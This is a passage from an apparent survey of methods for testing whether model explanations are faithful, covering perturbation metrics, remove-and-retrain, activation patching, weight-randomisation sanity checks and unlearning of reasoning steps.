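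An explanation's score on a perturbation-based metric depends on which perturbations the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing attribution methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbations, so a researcher can favour a method, deliberately or not, through that choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a simpler check, whether the attributions add up to the total change in output, and notes that some methods pass it trivially because they guarantee this property.

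### When the metrics disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent. The table gives their results, rescaled so that the model's score with all four features is 1. The best value in each column is in bold.

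| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. In this example, infidelity removes one feature at a time. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 0.10 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 0.05, so both seem unimportant. But removing them together lowers it by 0.95, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. Only comprehensiveness tests the effect of removing both.

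Shanklin and colleagues argue that perturbation-based metrics disagree because explanations are ambiguous. An explanation that cites "terrible" and "dull" could mean that the answer depended on those words, that those words were enough to produce it, or that deleting them would change its probability by a certain amount. The right metric therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for.

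In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their procedure switches groups of features from one profile to the other in every possible order, and assigns each group its average effect on the score. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the creditor "actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them, so it doesn't settle which of two faithful-looking lists an applicant should receive.

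This account of why the metrics disagree is convincing, and averaging them into one score would be a mistake. But Shanklin and colleagues consider only tests that leave the model unchanged, so even the right metric from their list doesn't show whether the explanation would change if the model worked differently.

### Keeping the altered input natural

An image with pixels removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, just as an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the pixels added to a plain background form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings.

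*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement can considerably affect explanations. It also cites Hooker and colleagues' argument that unnatural inputs make it hard to tell whether a model does worse because it has lost information or because the input is strange.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest, train a new model on the altered data, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with similar gaps, the gaps are no longer outside its training distribution. However, researchers must train a new model for each combination of attribution method and fraction of features removed.

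Retraining also changes what the test measures. If we deleted words like "terrible" and "dull" from every review, a new model might use the star rating instead and be just as accurate. The attribution method would then get a poor score, even if it had correctly identified the words the original model used. ROAR therefore tests whether the data contain a substitute for the cited features, not whether the original model relied on them.

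ROAD ("remove and debias") avoids retraining by replacing the deleted pixels with noisy estimates. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which studies vision systems for vehicles, prefers it to ROAR because it takes less computation, and to ordinary deletion because the pictures remain more natural. The drawback is that a good estimate may restore some of the information the test was meant to remove. If the model still recognises the picture, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the estimates may have restored too much of their information.

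Researchers can also measure how much damage the editing does by itself. *Evidence-RL* (2026) tests whether a model that answers questions about pictures relies on a particular object. It replaces the model's internal representation of the object with the average of neighbouring representations, and does the same to regions of similar size elsewhere in the picture. The score compares the drops in the log-probability of the model's answer:

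margin = tanh[ (drop for the object − average drop for other regions) / standard deviation of the other drops ]

The function tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. If masking one part of the picture disturbs the model as much as masking any other, the margin is close to zero. The researchers rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for answers that were correct and had high margins, and its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 67.1. This comparison with other regions is a good control, and more deletion tests should use it. However, it requires several extra runs for each answer, and someone has to propose which object matters.

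For text, some researchers use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete words at random. In the sufficiency test, the chance of keeping a word equals its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this can favour a method merely because its scores are high. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them exactly half those scores. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first and 1.2 for the second.

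Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words, and they repeat the test for different shares. The two metrics still favoured different methods after this correction. Huang and Chan's own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness for two language models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

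### Replacing activations

Some explanations cite a model's internal components instead of words or pixels. Researchers often test these explanations by activation patching, which means overwriting some of the model's activations with activations saved from a run on another input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The researchers then observe how the output changes.

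Suppose a researcher thinks that one component tells the model which country a question is about. The prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The measure is the logit difference, in this case how far the model's raw score for "Paris" exceeds its score for "Rome". The difference is 4 for the French prompt and −2 for the Italian one. When the researcher runs the Italian prompt with that component's activations from the French run, the difference becomes 2.5. A common way to express the effect is:

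share restored = (patched − Italian) / (French − Italian) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

The component therefore accounts for a large part of the difference between the two answers. A different prompt or metric might give a different result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the evaluation metric or how the input is corrupted could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

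*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that other researchers audit such experiments. Under its example checklist, auditors would check whether the altered inputs are natural and whether the measure suits the hypothesis. They would also reproduce some of the results, repeat the experiment with other measures and prompts, and look for redundant components. These precautions are sensible because a single patching result may depend as much on the experimental choices as on the network.

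Activation patching changes the model's internal computation, but it usually tests a researcher's explanation by measuring the model's answer. It tests the model's own explanation if the experimenter asks for one and observes that instead of the answer. The experiments with injected "thoughts" did something similar.

### Changing the model and watching the explanation

In the film review example, an explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose models A and B both give a probability of 0.90 that the review is negative. Model A relies on "terrible" and "dull", and model B relies on "1/5". We apply three attribution methods to both models. The first always cites words from a fixed list of insults. The second finds the right words, but a programming error makes it highlight the next important-looking word instead. The third works correctly.

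| Attribution method | Cites for model A | Cites for model B | Comprehensiveness for A | Comprehensiveness for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | "terrible", "dull" | "terrible", "dull" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Programming error | "pacing", "script" | "stars" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct | "terrible", "dull" | "1/5" | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In a test on model A alone, the fixed list does as well as the correct method. The list's explanation of A is true, but it would have been the same if the model had relied on the star rating. The highlights from the method with the programming error do change when the model changes, but they mark the wrong words, so they fail on content match and score close to zero on comprehensiveness.

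Testing comprehensiveness on model B as well would reveal the fixed list. A method that cites only a few words each time can score well on many models that use different words to reach the same answer only if its citations vary with the model. Researchers could therefore get much closer to the photographic test by using familiar metrics on a deliberately varied set of models, although they would need to know that those models work differently.

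To evaluate how much an explanation changes, we also need to know whether it should change. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation after a small change to the input, and treat a low value as desirable. They acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. Such an explanation would score perfectly even if the model's behavior changed and the explanation should have changed with it.

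*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) tries to improve on such measures by using the model's outputs, rather than the inputs' appearance, to judge whether two inputs are similar. This is better than assuming that a model treats two pictures alike because people would. But different processes can produce the same output, as models A and B show, and a faithful explanation should change when the process does.

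### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to a classifier. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the model had learnt remained. They made new maps at each stage and compared them with the originals.

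Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. A map of a bird still showed the bird even when the network could no longer recognise birds. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change, so those two methods passed the test.

Scrambling the weights left the outline of the bird visible in the Integrated Gradients maps, but it changed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The new maps therefore resembled the originals when the comparison ignored whether a pixel's influence was positive or negative, but were otherwise unrelated to them.

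Adebayo and colleagues compare the unchanged maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without using the classifier. The outlines look like a sensible explanation because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges. A map can therefore depend on the picture and still carry little information about the model.

In a second test, they trained a model to memorise shuffled training labels. They argue that if a map for a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

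Failing either test is strong evidence against using a method to learn about a particular model, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favor. A program that produced a new random map every time would pass, because its maps would change after the weights did. Scrambling also destroys the model's ability to answer, so it doesn't test whether a map can distinguish two working models that give the same answer.

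A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), also questions some of the failures and argues that the results depend on the task and the data. In its experiment, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one model was trained to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object each model had to identify and looked different from an untrained model's maps.

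This experiment improves on the original because both models work, both are given the same picture, and the researchers know which object each model should use. The test therefore covers content match as well as dependence. It suggests that a map may hardly change in the original test because the picture has only one object worth highlighting, though the unchanged bird maps remain a problem.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's output vary less smoothly, which would add noise to the gradients. A saliency map might then change because of this noise, even if it contained no useful information about the original weights.

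Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion goes too far, since the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Unlearning a step of the trace

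Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, also change the weights, but much more selectively. They object to editing the text of a trace because the model can still recover the deleted information from its weights. Their method, FUR, tries to remove the information from the weights instead:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a reasoning trace, and keep the question only if both answers agree.
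2. Split the trace into sentences and train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less likely. The training targets words that carry content, such as nouns and numbers, so that the copy doesn't simply forget how to write reasoning.
3. Ask the copy the same question without a trace.
4. Repeat for each sentence, starting from the original model each time.

If unlearning any sentence changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. A finer score measures how much the probability of the original answer y falls:

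score for step i = p(y | original model) − p(y | model that has unlearnt step i)

An edit that damaged the whole model could also change the answer, so Tutek and colleagues use several controls. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on science questions, unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted sentence by 43% on average. The model gave the same answer to 98% of other questions from the same set, and its accuracy on a general exam fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

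A comparison of FUR with adding a mistake to the trace covered four models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often than the mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations. For the Llama model on science questions, unlearning changed the answer 40% of the time and the mistake 16%. But for Phi-3 on questions that require combining facts, the rates were 22% for unlearning and 50% for the mistake. Evidently, a model's answer can sometimes depend on the written trace without depending on the same knowledge in the weights, and vice versa.

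Tutek and colleagues treat the FUR result as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer could mean that the trace is unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another valid route to the answer. They found that the more thoroughly a sentence was unlearnt, the more often the answer changed, with an average correlation of 0.94. They take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, which is plausible, but the same pattern could also occur if stronger unlearning removed related knowledge that the trace never mentioned. Unlearning an equally relevant fact from outside the trace would be a useful further control.

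FUR changes the weights, as parameter randomisation does, but like comprehensiveness, it removes what the explanation cites and measures the effect on the answer. A positive result shows that the knowledge stated in the trace supports the answer the model gives without writing a trace. It doesn't show that the model used the tested sentence when it wrote the trace, or that it would have written a different trace if it had reached the answer in another way.

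Tutek and colleagues also examined the traces that models wrote after unlearning. In cases where the answer changed whether or not the model wrote a trace, another language model judged that the new trace supported a different answer 67 to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. This is closer to the photographic test because it measures whether the explanation changes. But a model that writes a good argument for whatever answer it gives would also write a different trace when its answer changed. Cases where unlearning leaves the answer unchanged would be more informative, because if the model now reaches that answer by another route, a faithful trace should describe the new route.

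Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to traces that had failed the hint test. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that was faithful under FUR, for every kind of hint and every question set. Gemma's answers were less sensitive to unlearning but more sensitive to replacing the trace with an ellipsis. These results are compatible because a trace can state a fact that the model relies on, even if the text itself has little effect on the answer, and still omit the hint that decided the answer, such as a professor's opinion.

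The table compares the main tests of attributions, reasoning traces and self-explanations.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester watches | Relation tested | What a pass fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting a trace | The trace | The answer | Answer-on-trace dependence | Why the model wrote the trace |
| Resampling a sentence | One sentence, replaced by another the model might write | The answer | The answer's dependence on that sentence | That the sentence matters in the way a reader would expect |
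| Planted hint or inserted word | The question | The answer, and whether the explanation mentions the change | Whether the explanation cites a known cause | That it cites other causes or describes this one correctly |
| Predicting answers to altered questions | The question | A reader's predictions, with and without the explanation | Agreement between explanation and behaviour | That the explanation describes the internal process |
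| Training in preferences | The model's preferences, through its training data | The preferences it states | Agreement between self-reports and choices | That the reports depend on the preferences behind the choices |
| Injecting a concept or replacing a neuron's value | The activations | The self-report | Explanation-on-process dependence | That the model can explain its ordinary decisions |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion | The parts of the input that the explanation cites, or all the others | The answer's probability | The answer's dependence on what the explanation cites | That the explanation would change if the process did |
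| Infidelity | The input, in many ways | The size of each change in output | Whether attributions predict those changes | That they predict other changes, or would differ for another process |
| Activation patching | The activations | The answer | The answer's dependence on an internal component | That the model's own explanation reflects that component |
| Parameter randomisation | The weights | The attribution map | Explanation-on-process dependence | That the map cites the right features |
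| Unlearning a step | The weights | The answer without a trace | The answer's dependence on knowledge stated in the trace | That the model used the step, or would have omitted it after reasoning differently |
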